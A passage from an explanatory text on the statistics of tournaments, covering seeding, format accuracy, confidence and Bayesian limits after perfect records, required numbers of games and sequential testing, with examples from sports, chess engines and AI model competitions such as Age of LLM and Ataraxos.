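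A fixed q causes larger errors when strengths are far apart. Lopez and colleagues found that the better team had more than a 75% chance of winning at a neutral venue in about 27% of basketball pairings, but in almost no baseball or ice hockey pairings. In a field like basketball's, a fixed q gives the weakest agents too good a chance and hides how close the contest among the strongest may be.

Using a different model, Sire and Redner calculate that standings reflect strength only if each team plays many more than (T/(1 − x_min))² games, where T is the number of teams and x_min is the lowest strength on a scale where the highest is 1. As in the previous model, this threshold grows with the square of the number of teams. It is about 130 games for the eight-team baseball leagues of 1901 to 1960. Those teams played 154 games a season, which Sire and Redner judge just long enough to separate neighbouring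 teams. For a 15-team league with the later spread of strengths, the threshold is about 700 games, far more than the 162 that teams now play.

### Seeding

Seeding means arranging the draw by estimated strength, usually so that the strongest agents cannot meet early. The standard draw for eight agents pairs 1 with 8, 4 with 5, 2 with 7 and 3 with 6. Agents 1 and 2 are in opposite halves, so they can meet only in the final.

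In the fixed-upset model, seeding cannot help the best agent, because that agent has the same chance of beating every opponent. When the chances depend on the opponent, seeding matters, but its benefit is limited by the accuracy of the organiser's estimates of the agents' strength. Sziklai and colleagues found that seeding by the true order improved their measures of accuracy by up to 10%, but by at most 3% when the seeds had errors as large as those they found in real chess ratings.

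Standard seeding can even favour a weaker agent over a stronger one. *The “No Justice in the Universe” Phenomenon*, by Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin, describes an example that Allen Schwenk published in 2000. In it, the second seed is more likely than the first to win the tournament, although the first seed is at least as likely to beat each opponent.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each always beat agents 6, 7 and 8 and have a 60% chance against agents 3, 4 and 5. Agent 1 beats agent 2 in 51% of games, and all games among the other six are even. Agents 1 and 2 both play opponents they always beat in the first round. Agent 1 then plays 4 or 5, so it reaches the final 60% of the time. Agent 2 plays the winner of 3 against 6, which is agent 6 half the time, so agent 2 reaches the final 80% of the time. Agent 2 wins 43% of tournaments and agent 1 wins 32%.

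Schwenk's remedy was to randomise the draw within groups of similarly ranked players. Hegarty and colleagues report that no major sports competition had adopted it, though some use a fully random draw, as English football's FA Cup does in its later rounds.

When earlier games in the same event determine the seeds, losing one can improve a team's chances of winning the event. At the 2006 Olympics, Sweden's ice hockey team lost its last group game 3–0 to Slovakia, so it met Switzerland instead of Canada in the quarter-final. Sweden went on to win the gold medal, and the loss may have improved its chances. Rumours that it lost on purpose have persisted ever since.

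### Comparing formats by simulation

According to *Tournament design*, simulation studies broadly agree that a single knockout is the least accurate format, that a double knockout improves on it and that a round robin usually does better. They disagree about the Swiss format, which older studies rated poorly, in contrast to the result from Sziklai and colleagues mentioned earlier.

The comparison covers six sets of win probabilities, three of them from real ratings in chess, football and tennis. Losers in the knockout played on for the lower places so that it produced a full ranking. This brought it to 80 games for 32 players, the same number as a five-round Swiss. The measure was how often the Swiss ranking had fewer pairs of players in the wrong order than the knockout ranking.

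| Win probabilities from | How often the Swiss was more accurate than the knockout |
|---|---|
| Chess ratings | 56% |
| Football ratings | 67% |
| Tennis ratings | 71% |
| Artificial field with very large gaps | 94% |

In a field as close as elite chess, the better format thus wins the comparison only slightly more than half the time. Much of the Swiss's advantage also comes from ranking the lower places more accurately, because one unlucky loss does not end an agent's tournament. It was about as good as the knockout at identifying the winner. A full round robin was more accurate than either across the whole ranking, but it took 496 games.

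Adding rounds to a Swiss-system tournament brings diminishing returns. In *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, Csató and Sziklai (2026) simulated chess events for 16 teams, one of them clearly stronger than the others. The stronger team had a 71.5% chance of winning each match, 18.4% of drawing and 10.1% of losing. Among the longer versions of the event, adding rounds raised its chance of finishing first only from 67% to 71%. Over nine rounds, the same team would win every match just 5% of the time and go unbeaten 38% of the time, so even a clear favourite usually wins such an event with at least one draw or loss.

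AI researchers face the same choices when a language model judges the games. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning by having a judge model compare pairs of attempts at the same task. Knockouts with a random draw were unreliable because good attempts eliminated each other early, so the researchers first compared every attempt with one reference attempt and used the results to seed the knockout. For 16 attempts, this takes about 30 comparisons instead of the 120 in a round robin, and they report nearly the same accuracy. These seeds come from fresh comparisons on the task itself, which may explain why they help more than seeds based on past ratings did in the chess simulations.

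*PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models as therapists, similarly reports that a four-round Swiss tournament closely matched a full round robin at about half the cost. Both comparisons measured accuracy against a round robin with the same judge, so they show that the cheaper format reproduces the judge's ranking, but not that the ranking is right.

A judge may also have no consistent ranking of the models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies judges that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It recommends comparing every model with every other, or using a Swiss-style schedule that needs fewer comparisons, instead of comparing them all with one fixed opponent. If the judge always decides this way in a knockout between A, B and C, the model that goes straight to the final always wins, so the draw decides the winner.

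## What a perfect record proves about strength

The calculations so far start from an agent's strength and give the chance of a perfect record. Someone reading a results table knows the record and wants to infer the strength. A confidence interval gives the range of win probabilities that fit the record. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the agent has a particular strength, but it requires an assumption, made before seeing the record, about how likely each strength is.

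In their simple form, both methods assume that games are independent and that the agent was chosen before its first game. A knockout of 128 equal agents always produces a 7–0 champion, so anyone who treated that champion as chosen in advance would always wrongly conclude that it was stronger than its opponents.

### The lowest win probability that fits

A confidence interval leaves out the values of the win probability p that would make the observed record too unlikely. A 95% interval allows a 5% chance of error, usually split equally between its two ends, so its lower limit is the value of p at which the chance of winning all n games, p^n, is 2.5%:

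p^n = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval has an upper limit of 100%, because an agent that always wins would certainly produce a perfect record. The lower limit for seven wins is 59%, because an agent with a lower win probability goes 7–0 in fewer than 2.5% of tournaments. For 12 wins it is 74%. The table also gives the limits from two other methods, which the following pages explain.

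| Record | Exact lower limit | Wilson lower limit | Bayesian lower limit (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| 5–0 | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| 6–0 | 54% | 61% | 59% |
| 7–0 | 59% | 65% | 63% |
| 12–0 | 74% | 76% | 75% |
| 20–0 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 36–0 | 90% | 90% | 91% |

Five straight wins leave the exact lower limit on an agent's win probability below 50%, because an agent with an even chance in every game wins five in a row 3.1% of the time. Six straight wins raise the limit above 50%, but raising it above 90% takes 36. A single loss makes a large difference in a short tournament. The exact interval for a 6–1 record runs from 42% to 99.6%, so the agent may be weaker than its opponents.

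Someone who wants only a lower limit can put the whole 5% at that end, which gives 0.05^(1/n), or 65% for seven wins. Under the rule of three, a shortcut based on this limit, an agent with n straight wins has at most about a 3/n chance of failing to win a game. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. In *LLM CHESS*, o3 won 30 straight games against a random mover, so by this rule it fails to win at most 10% of such games. The exact figure is 9.5%. The rule always overstates the limit, and for seven wins it gives 43% instead of 35%, so it is too rough for most tournaments. For the two-sided limits in the table, the 3 becomes 3.7.

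### Why the usual interval has no width

The interval in most textbooks uses a normal approximation. If an agent wins a share s of its n games, the interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

After a perfect record, s is 1, so the part under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, no matter how many games the agent has played. For a 6–1 record, the interval runs from 60% to 112%.

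Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same failure when a language model answers every test question correctly. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also did badly. It can't help with a perfect record, because resampling seven wins always gives seven wins.

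The normal interval is least reliable for strong agents. An agent with a 95% chance of winning each game wins all seven about 70% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which misses the true value. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains this agent's true win probability in only about 30% of tournaments.

Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the collapse by measuring the spread differently. The normal interval estimates the spread from the observed win share, which implies no spread at all after a perfect record. Wilson's method takes each candidate value of p and uses the spread that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n). It keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of these standard deviations from the observed share. For a perfect record, the lower limit is where 1 − p equals 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which simplifies to

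p = n / (n + 3.84)

This gives 65% for seven wins and 76% for 12.

Statisticians disagree about whether the exact interval is too wide. Seven games can produce only eight different win totals, so no simple interval can be wrong exactly 5% of the time for every strength. The exact method guarantees that the error rate never exceeds 5%, so the rate is usually well below that. If an agent has a 50% chance of winning each of seven games, the exact interval excludes 50% only after a 7–0 or 0–7 record, which happens 1.6% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this wastefully conservative. For samples of up to 40, they recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, which comes from a Bayesian calculation.

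The two intervals that Brown and colleagues recommend, Wilson and Jeffreys, work poorly for perfect records. An agent with a 64% win probability goes 7–0 in 4.4% of tournaments, and each time the Wilson lower limit of 65% wrongly excludes its true strength. The Jeffreys limit for seven wins is even higher, at 71%. Brown and colleagues therefore also give a modified Jeffreys interval that uses the exact limit, 59%, for a perfect record. Wilson's interval suits a table of mixed results, but the exact limit is safer for a claim that depends on one perfect record.

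Every interval becomes too narrow if the games are not independent. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested agents on arcade-style games and reported Wilson intervals for the win rates, which were often 0% or 100%. Three search programs each won all 25 runs of a shooting game called *Aliens*, which gives a lower limit of 87% by the Wilson method and 86% by the exact method. However, the 25 runs were five attempts at each of five levels, and attempts at the same level may succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only five independent results and the exact limit would be 48%.

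Games in a tournament can form groups when they share a starting position or an opponent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped data and found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

### The probability that the winner is the weaker agent

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tournaments. The probability that this particular agent is weaker than its opponents also depends on how common weaker agents were to begin with, so the interval alone does not give it.

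Suppose an agent's win probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, and the two were equally likely before the tournament. Seven straight wins then have a chance of either 2.80% or 0.16%, so the record is about 17 times as probable for the stronger agent. This figure, (0.6/0.4)^7, is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds before the tournament gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

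If an agent is equally likely beforehand to be the stronger or the weaker kind, a 7–0 record makes the odds 17 to 1 that it is the stronger, which leaves a 5.5% chance that it is the weaker. People often confuse this 5.5% with 0.16%, the chance that a weaker agent wins all seven games. The 5.5% is much higher because stronger agents rarely win all seven either.

The chance that an agent with seven straight wins is the weaker kind depends on how common each kind is and on their win probabilities. If only one agent in ten has the higher win probability, the odds after seven wins are 17 to 9 that the agent is the stronger kind, so the chance that it is the weaker is 35%. If the two win probabilities are instead 0.55 and 0.45, the likelihood ratio falls to 4.1, and the chance is 20% even if both kinds are equally likely beforehand.

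An agent's win probability can usually take any value from 0 to 1, so the starting assumption, called a prior, has to cover that whole range. Statisticians often use a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because it is simple to update. After n straight wins, it becomes Beta(a + n, b). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all win probabilities as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the true value is below x after n straight wins is x^(n+1), so an agent with seven straight wins has a 0.5^8, or 0.39%, chance of being weaker than its opponents. The Bayesian lower limit for n wins is the same as the exact limit for n + 1 wins, as the earlier table shows.

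In closely matched fields, a prior concentrated near 50% is more realistic. The more concentrated it is, the less seven wins can change it.

| Prior for the win probability | Chance of being the weaker after 7–0 | After 12–0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 0.39% | 0.012% |
| Either 60% or 40%, equally likely | 5.5% | 0.77% |
| Centred on 50%, with 95% of it between 29% and 71%: Beta(10, 10) | 8.4% | 1.5% |
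| Centred on 50%, with 95% of it between 40% and 60%: Beta(50, 50) | 25% | 13% |

The last prior is equivalent to about 100 earlier games split evenly, so seven wins raise the best estimate of the agent's win probability only from 50% to 53%.

Critics of Bayesian methods object that a prior may be arbitrary and bias the result. The exact interval needs no prior, and its guarantee holds whatever the true win probability is. Bowyer and colleagues, who favour Bayesian methods for small tests, use a uniform prior so that the results determine the interval. In their simulations, this Bayesian interval was about as reliable as Wilson's for a single model. It generally did no worse than the normal interval, even when the true success rates were mostly high or mostly low, contrary to the prior. They also argue that only a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model is better than another,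 which people often want to know.

The uniform prior is not neutral, though, because it implies that one agent in eight goes 7–0, compared with one in 128 when every game is even. That rate may be reasonable for a field of very unequal language models, but not for a baseball league, where even the strongest teams win only about 60% of their games. An organiser can check a prior against the results of other agents in the same field. If people cannot agree on a prior, they can still each combine the likelihood ratio for two stated strengths with their own prior odds.

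### Better than its opponents, or the best in the field

When the opponents differ in strength, the exact limit applies to the agent's average win probability against those it met, because its chance of beating them all is at most that average raised to the power n. An agent whose average is below 59% therefore goes 7–0 less than 2.5% of the time.

A 7–0 record is good evidence that an agent is better than its opponents on average, but often poor evidence that it is the best in the field. In the earlier round robin with two strong agents and six weaker ones, the best agent has a 40% chance of finishing 7–0 and the second-best has a 24% chance, so the record favours the best by a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 to 1. The exact limit is correct for both, because the best wins 89% of its games on average and the second-best 84%. If one of the eight finishes 7–0, it is the best agent 63% of the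 time and the second-best 37%.

Most of the games in a 7–0 record give little evidence of whether an agent is the best or the second-best. The win over the other top agent contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and the six wins over weaker agents contribute 1.38 in total. An agent would need to go 7–0 in six such tournaments before the evidence that it is the best rather than the second-best exceeded 20 to 1.

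### GPT-5.5's seven wins in *Age of LLM*

In June 2026 a language model finished a small AI tournament with a 7–0 record. The tournament, described in *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), had 15 models play 54 games of a two-player war game. Each model tries to destroy the other's base on a 13-by-7 grid. It sees only the area near its own units and buildings, and it can send messages, threats and peace offers. Nuclear launches decided 46 games, tanks decided four, and accepted ultimatums decided three. The remaining game ended in an agreed draw.

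OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won all seven of its games, six by nuclear launch and one with tanks. The table gives the five models that scored the most points per game and the two that scored the fewest, with exact intervals calculated from their wins.

| Model | Wins–losses–draws | Exact 95% interval for the win probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7–0–0 | 59% to 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 8–2–0 | 44% to 97% |
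| MiniMax M3 | 5–2–0 | 29% to 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2–1–0 | 9% to 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9–5–1 | 32% to 84% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0–5–0 | 0% to 52% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0–4–0 | 0% to 60% |

There is good evidence that GPT-5.5, ranked first, is stronger than Grok 4.3, ranked last, even though their intervals just overlap. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its games and Grok 4.3 lost all four. If they were equally strong and had faced equally strong opponents, the chance of their seven wins and four losses being divided this way would be one in 330. The evidence that GPT-5.5 is stronger than Gemini Flash 3.5, ranked second, is much weaker. Together they lost two of their 17 games, and both losses were Gemini Flash 3.5's. If the two models were equal, that would happen a third of the time.

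Ricci gives the same interval for GPT-5.5, about 0.59 to 1.00, and warns against treating the record as "established invincibility". The paper presents the ranking as a preliminary description. Each model played 3 to 15 games, and the pairings did not form a round robin, so the models faced different opponents. A Bradley–Terry analysis, which adjusts for the opponents, produced almost the same order, but Ricci expected this from so few games and does not count it as confirmation of the ranking. The intervals for the top three overlapped in this analysis too. The basic Bradley–Terry model also has no finite strength estimate for an agent that never loses.

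The models also did not systematically replay their games with sides exchanged. The starting player was chosen at random, and the first player won 24 of the 53 decisive games. Ricci concludes that moving first gave no advantage, but the Wilson interval for that share runs from 33% to 59%, so there were too few games to detect a moderate one.

It is also unclear which rules the measured strength applies to. The games used seven versions of the software, and only 36 games came after an update that halved the damage needed to destroy a base. The instructions to the models included two pieces of tactical advice that Ricci later removed. The "high" reasoning setting may also have meant different amounts of reasoning on different services.

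The seven wins are still good evidence that GPT-5.5 was better than the average of the opponents it met. Records in this field ranged from 7–0 to 0–5, so a prior concentrated near 50% would be hard to defend. Under a uniform prior, the chance that GPT-5.5 was weaker than that average is only 0.4%. The wins don't establish whether it was the best of the 15 models. For a stable ranking, Ricci recommends at least 20 games for every pair of models, with sides exchanged, which comes to at least 2,100 games for 15 models.

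### Ataraxos against a Stratego champion

A record with a loss can be better evidence of strength than a perfect one. In Stratego, a two-player board game, each player has 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's. Researchers from four American universities built Ataraxos, a program that beat top-ranked human players by a large margin, and published the work in *Nature*, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). The program learned from 163 million games against itself and uses a second neural network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

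The Ataraxos team's published match archive covers 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks ranked first. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four.

A sign test measures how surprising this result would be if the two were equally strong. It ignores the draws, which favour neither side, and treats each of the 16 decisive games as a coin toss. Ataraxos wins every game in one of the 65,536 possible sequences and loses exactly one game in 16 of them, so the chance of a result at least this good is 17/65,536, or about 0.03%. An agent with an even chance in each game has a 0.78% chance of going 7–0, which is about 30 times as likely. The exact confidence interval for Ataraxos's chance of winning a decisive game runs from 70% to 99.8%.

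The likelihood ratio also shows how little the loss matters. If the win probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, each loss cancels one win, so a 15–1 record is as strong evidence as 14 straight wins. The ratio is 1.5^14, or about 292 to 1, compared with about 17 to 1 for a 7–0 record.

The 20 games were not fully independent, because Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next. He knew that Ataraxos would not change its strategy during the series, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them. The Ataraxos archive reports that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. The series lasted three weeks, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), so one bad day for Niemeijer is unlikely to explain the score.

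Beating the leading human player does not prove that Ataraxos would beat everyone else, since another player's style might suit it less well. InternetUA reports that the program won 38 of 40 games against participants who challenged it at the 2025 world championship. The exact interval for that win rate runs from 83% to 99%. Those opponents chose to play, so they may not have been the strongest players at the event.

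## How many games to play and when to stop

An organiser can choose the number of games in advance so that the result will probably show which agent is stronger. Most tournaments are too short for this. If an agent has an even chance in each of seven games, 7–0 is the only winning score it would reach less than 5% of the time. An agent that wins 60% of its games goes 7–0 in 2.8% of tournaments, so by this standard seven games would almost always fail to show its advantage.

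### Fixing the number in advance

The organiser of a match between two agents has to choose the smallest win probability worth detecting and two acceptable risks. The first, often set at 5%, is the risk of calling one agent stronger when the two are equal. The second is the risk of failing to detect an agent's advantage when it has the chosen win probability. If the second risk is 20%, the match has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that advantage.

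Suppose an organiser wants to detect an agent that has at least a 75% chance of winning each game. An agent with an even chance wins 16 or more of 23 games 4.7% of the time, so the organiser can call an agent stronger if it wins at least 16 and keep the error below 5%. An agent with a 75% chance reaches 16 wins 80% of the time. With fewer than 23 games, no cut-off keeps the error below 5% and also detects that agent 80% of the time.

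For longer matches, a normal approximation gives nearly the same answer:

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

By chance, a result falls more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time, and more than 0.842 above it 20% of the time. For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.823 + 0.412 = 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 153 games.

| Win probability of the stronger agent | Elo difference | Games needed | Cost at Game Arena's poker price |
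|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 191 | 23 | $820 |
| 0.60 | 70 | about 150 | $5,300 |
| 0.55 | 35 | about 620 | $22,000 |
| 0.51 | 7 | about 15,500 | $550,000 |

The last column assumes that each 100-hand poker session costs $35.51, as it did for Plomecka and colleagues. At that price, few organisers would pay for enough sessions to identify the better of two agents when it wins only 51% of sessions.

These numbers apply when the organiser is testing whether one particular agent, named before the match, is stronger. If either agent could turn out to be stronger, 1.96 replaces 1.645 and the 60% case needs 194 games instead of 153. Reducing the risk of missing a real advantage from 20% to 5% has a larger effect, raising the 153 games to about 265.

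### Why half the gap takes four times the games

As in a league, the stronger agent's advantage grows faster than the effect of luck. Over n games, an agent with win probability p wins on average n(p − 0.5) more games than half. The standard deviation of its wins is about √n/2. To meet both conditions, the average advantage must be about 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations:

n(p − 0.5) ≈ 2.49 × √n/2, so n ≈ 1.55 / (p − 0.5)²

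Halving the gap between p and one half therefore quadruples the games. A gap a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

Finding out which agent is stronger takes far fewer games than measuring the gap precisely. In *Do You need more than 1000 games really?*, Jouni reports three matches of 1,000 games between a development version of the chess engine Stockfish and Stockfish 14. In the first, the new version won 131 games, drew 810 and lost 59. H. G. Muller replied that this is about five standard deviations from equality, so one match was enough to show which version was stronger. The estimated gap was 25 Elo points in the first two matches and 19 in the third. That variation is normal, because the 95% margin of error for one such match is about nine points either way.

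### How draws change the sum

Draws reduce the random variation in an agent's score. If two nearly equal agents draw a share d of their games, the variance of one game's score is (1 − d)/4, compared with 1/4 without draws. The number of games needed to detect a given expected score is therefore multiplied by 1 − d. When 84% of games end in draws, as among Berg's top-rated engines, detecting an expected score of 51% takes about 2,500 games, compared with 15,500 without draws.

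However, draws also bring the expected score closer to 50%. An agent that wins 60% of decisive games has an expected score of 60% without draws, but only 55% if half the games are drawn. It needs about 150 decisive games to show its advantage, which means about 300 games in all, or about 950 if 84% are drawn. A higher draw rate therefore reduces the number of games needed to detect a given expected score but increases the number needed to detect a given advantage in decisive games.

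Ciarrochi (2006), in *revised statistics table*, simulated matches between equal chess engines that drew 32% of their games, to find the score an engine reaches by luck at most 5% of the time. That score was 75% in 10 games, 57.5% in 100 and 52.2% in 1,000. With 12% draws, the cut-off for 10 games rose to 80%. These cut-offs limit only the risk of calling one engine stronger when the two are equal. An engine whose true expected score equals the cut-off reaches it only about half the time.

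### What forty games can settle

Game Arena plays at most 40 chess games between any two models. Without draws, the 95% margin around an even score in 40 games is 1.96 × 0.5/√40, or 15.5 percentage points. A model must therefore score more than 65.5% to show that it is stronger, which is the expected score with a lead of about 110 Elo points. A model with exactly that lead would pass the threshold only half the time, so 40 games reliably identify the stronger model only when the gap is larger. With the 20 games per pair that Ricci recommends for *Age of LLM*, the threshold corresponds to a lead of about 160 points.

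*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a gap of 50 Elo points from win rates alone takes at least 356 games per pair. The study used 10 to 18 games per pair for each type of game and relied on pooling, which gave every model more than 100 games.

### Finding the best of several agents

A tournament with many entrants needs more games per agent, because each extra rival might also finish first by luck. Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and a gambler who wants to find the machine with the highest average payout.

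Suppose k agents each play n games against the same set of opponents. The best agent's win rate is higher than every rival's by a gap Δ. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one particular rival finishes level or ahead is at most e^(−nΔ²). There are k − 1 rivals, so the chance that any of them does so is at most k − 1 times as large. Keeping this total below an error rate δ requires

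n = ln((k − 1)/δ) / Δ²

| Agents (k) | Games per agent | Games in all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 |
| 8 | 494 | 4,000 |
| 39 | 663 | 26,000 |
| 100 | 759 | 76,000 |

The table uses a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% error rate. The formula gives a conservative upper estimate, so somewhat fewer games would be enough. Because k appears inside a logarithm, going from 2 agents to 100 multiplies the games per agent by only about 2.5. The total number of games rises much faster because there are 50 times as many agents.

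This plan gives every agent the same number of games, which wastes games when some rivals are far behind. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (2015) cites a lower bound by Kaufmann and colleagues on the total number of games. Up to a constant factor, it is the sum of 1/gap² over all rivals, multiplied by ln(1/δ). If one rival is 10 points behind the best agent and six others are 30 points behind, the close rival adds 100 to the sum and the other six together add 67. A good schedule would therefore drop the six distant rivals early and use most of its games on the close one.

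*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) distinguishes two versions of the problem. With a fixed budget, the organiser chooses the number of games and tries to minimise the error. With fixed confidence, the organiser chooses the error rate and plays until the evidence is strong enough. Fixed confidence can save many games, but only if the stopping rule accounts for repeated checks of the results.

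### Stopping when the score looks good

The obvious way to save games is to watch the score and stop as soon as it looks convincing. This produces many false winners.

Suppose an organiser runs up to 20 games between two equal agents. After each game, the organiser checks whether one named agent's record would pass a 5% test designed for that number of games. The record first passes at 5–0, 7–1, 9–2, 10–3, 12–4 or 13–5. By stopping at the first of these scores, the organiser wrongly calls the agent stronger in 9.9% of matches. If the organiser tested only after all 20 games, the agent would need 15 wins, which it gets by luck 2.1% of the time. An organiser who stops early and would declare either agent stronger makes a false claim in almost 20% of matches.

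Each check is another chance for a lucky run to produce a false result, so the overall error rate grows with the number of checks. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 medical paper, gives the overall error rate when researchers repeat a two-sided 5% test at equal intervals.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
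| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Someone who can keep running games between two equal agents for ever will eventually reach a score that makes them look different. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that this kind of error is hard to detect from the data alone. A 10–3 result looks the same whether the organiser planned 13 games or stopped there because the score was good, so a reader needs to know the stopping rule. Ciarrochi likewise tells chess programmers to fix the number of games before the match and draw no conclusions until it is over.

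A simple remedy is to plan a few checks and make each one stricter. If each of five checks has a 1% error rate, the total error rate is at most 5%. An organiser who wants to check after every game needs a different kind of test.

### The sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. It updates the likelihood ratio after every game. For a match without draws, it works as follows.

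1. Before the first game, the organiser chooses two win probabilities to compare, such as 0.6 and 0.4, and an acceptable error rate for each conclusion.
2. The ratio starts at 1. After a win, the organiser multiplies it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After a loss, the organiser multiplies it by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.
3. With 5% error rates, the match ends in favour of 0.6 when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. It ends in favour of 0.4 when the ratio falls to 1/19.
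4. Until then, the agents keep playing.

Eight straight wins are enough to choose a win probability of 0.6 over 0.4, because each win multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5, and 1.5^8 is 25.6. A 7–0 record falls just short, with a ratio of 17.1. Each loss cancels one win, so the match ends when one agent is eight wins ahead. If the true win probability is 0.6, the match takes 37 games on average and picks the weaker agent 3.8% of the time. A match of fixed length would need about 65 games for a 5% error rate.

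Choosing between 0.6 and 0.5 takes more games because the two hypotheses predict more similar results. A win multiplies the ratio by only 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so it takes 17 straight wins to pass 19.

The organiser can check this ratio after every game without raising the false-positive rate. If the two agents are equal, each game is equally likely to multiply the ratio by 1.2 or 0.8. These average 1, so the average ratio stays at 1 however long they play. If the ratio reached 20 in more than 5% of matches, stopping there would make the average higher than 1, which is impossible. A limit of 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, even without a lower limit. Wald's 19 is an approximation for a test with both limits.

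*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) checked this by simulating 10,000 series of up to 500 tosses of a fair coin. After every toss, the test compared a 0.65 probability of heads with 0.5, and it stopped if the ratio reached 20. It wrongly rejected the fair coin in 4.2% of series. When the probability of heads was 0.65, the test typically needed about 50 tosses.

This guarantee holds only if the hypotheses are fixed in advance. In the same simulation, a version that replaced 0.65 with whatever probability best fitted the tosses so far was wrong 22.5% of the time. A poor choice of hypothesis can also make the test miss a real difference. When the true probability was 0.55 and the test compared 0.8 with 0.5, the ratio never reached the limit in 500 series of 300 tosses. A coin that gives 55% heads looks much more like a fair coin than like one that gives 80%.

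The table shows how many games a sequential test saves when both error rates are 5%, assuming no draws. The test compares the hypothesis that two agents are equal with the hypothesis that one is stronger by a given number of Elo points.

| Elo difference tested | Fixed number of games | Sequential average if either hypothesis is true | Sequential average if the truth lies midway |
|---|---|---|---|
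| 100 | 130 | 65 | 110 |
| 70 | 265 | 130 | 210 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 6,400 | 10,500 |
| 2 | 330,000 | 160,000 | 260,000 |

The sequential test takes about half as many games when one of the hypotheses is true. It saves only about a fifth of them when the true difference lies midway between the hypotheses, and a single test can run much longer than the average. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make language-model evaluation more efficient, similarly notes that close models may need almost the full set of test questions. An organiser with limited resources therefore also needs to set a maximum number of games, and should report a match as undecided if it reaches that limit.

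Other researchers can check a decision to stop early only if they know how it was made. For agents in games with hidden information, such as poker, *AV-AIVAT* (2026) proposes publishing the results up to the stopping point, the stopping rule, the confidence level and the test's other settings.

### How Stockfish tests its changes

Chess-engine programmers routinely use sequential tests because most of their improvements are very small. Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, plays the engine with a proposed change against the engine without it. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Stockfish first compares a gain of 0 points with a gain of 2 in fast games. If the change passes, a second test compares gains of 0.5 and 2.5 in slower games. Developers of weaker engines, where larger improvements are still possible, commonly use 0 and 10.

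Fishtest differs from the simple test in three ways, according to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*. It estimates unknown quantities, such as the share of draws, from the results. It scores games in pairs, which saves many games. It measures gains in normalized Elo, a scale that compares the gain with the random spread of the results. The expected length of a test then depends only on the two values compared, regardless of the draw rate.

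Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) gives the results of a February 2026 test that shows how many games this takes. A programmer had changed Stockfish's rule for abandoning unpromising lines of search.

| | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 89,472 | 95,880 |
| Wins for the new version | 23,291 | 24,537 |
| Losses | 22,895 | 24,098 |
| Draws | 43,286 | 47,245 |
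| Final logarithm of the likelihood ratio | 2.94 | 2.96 |

Fishtest reports the logarithm of the ratio, and its limits of −2.94 and 2.94 are the logarithms of 1/19 and 19. The change passed both tests after a total of 185,352 games. The new version's advantage was only about 1.5 ordinary Elo points. On the normalized scale, it was about 3 points in the fast games, above the upper value of 2, which explains why the fast test ended well before the 160,000 games in the table above.

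A change that makes no difference at either speed has at most a 5% chance of passing each test, so it passes both at most about once in 400 attempts.

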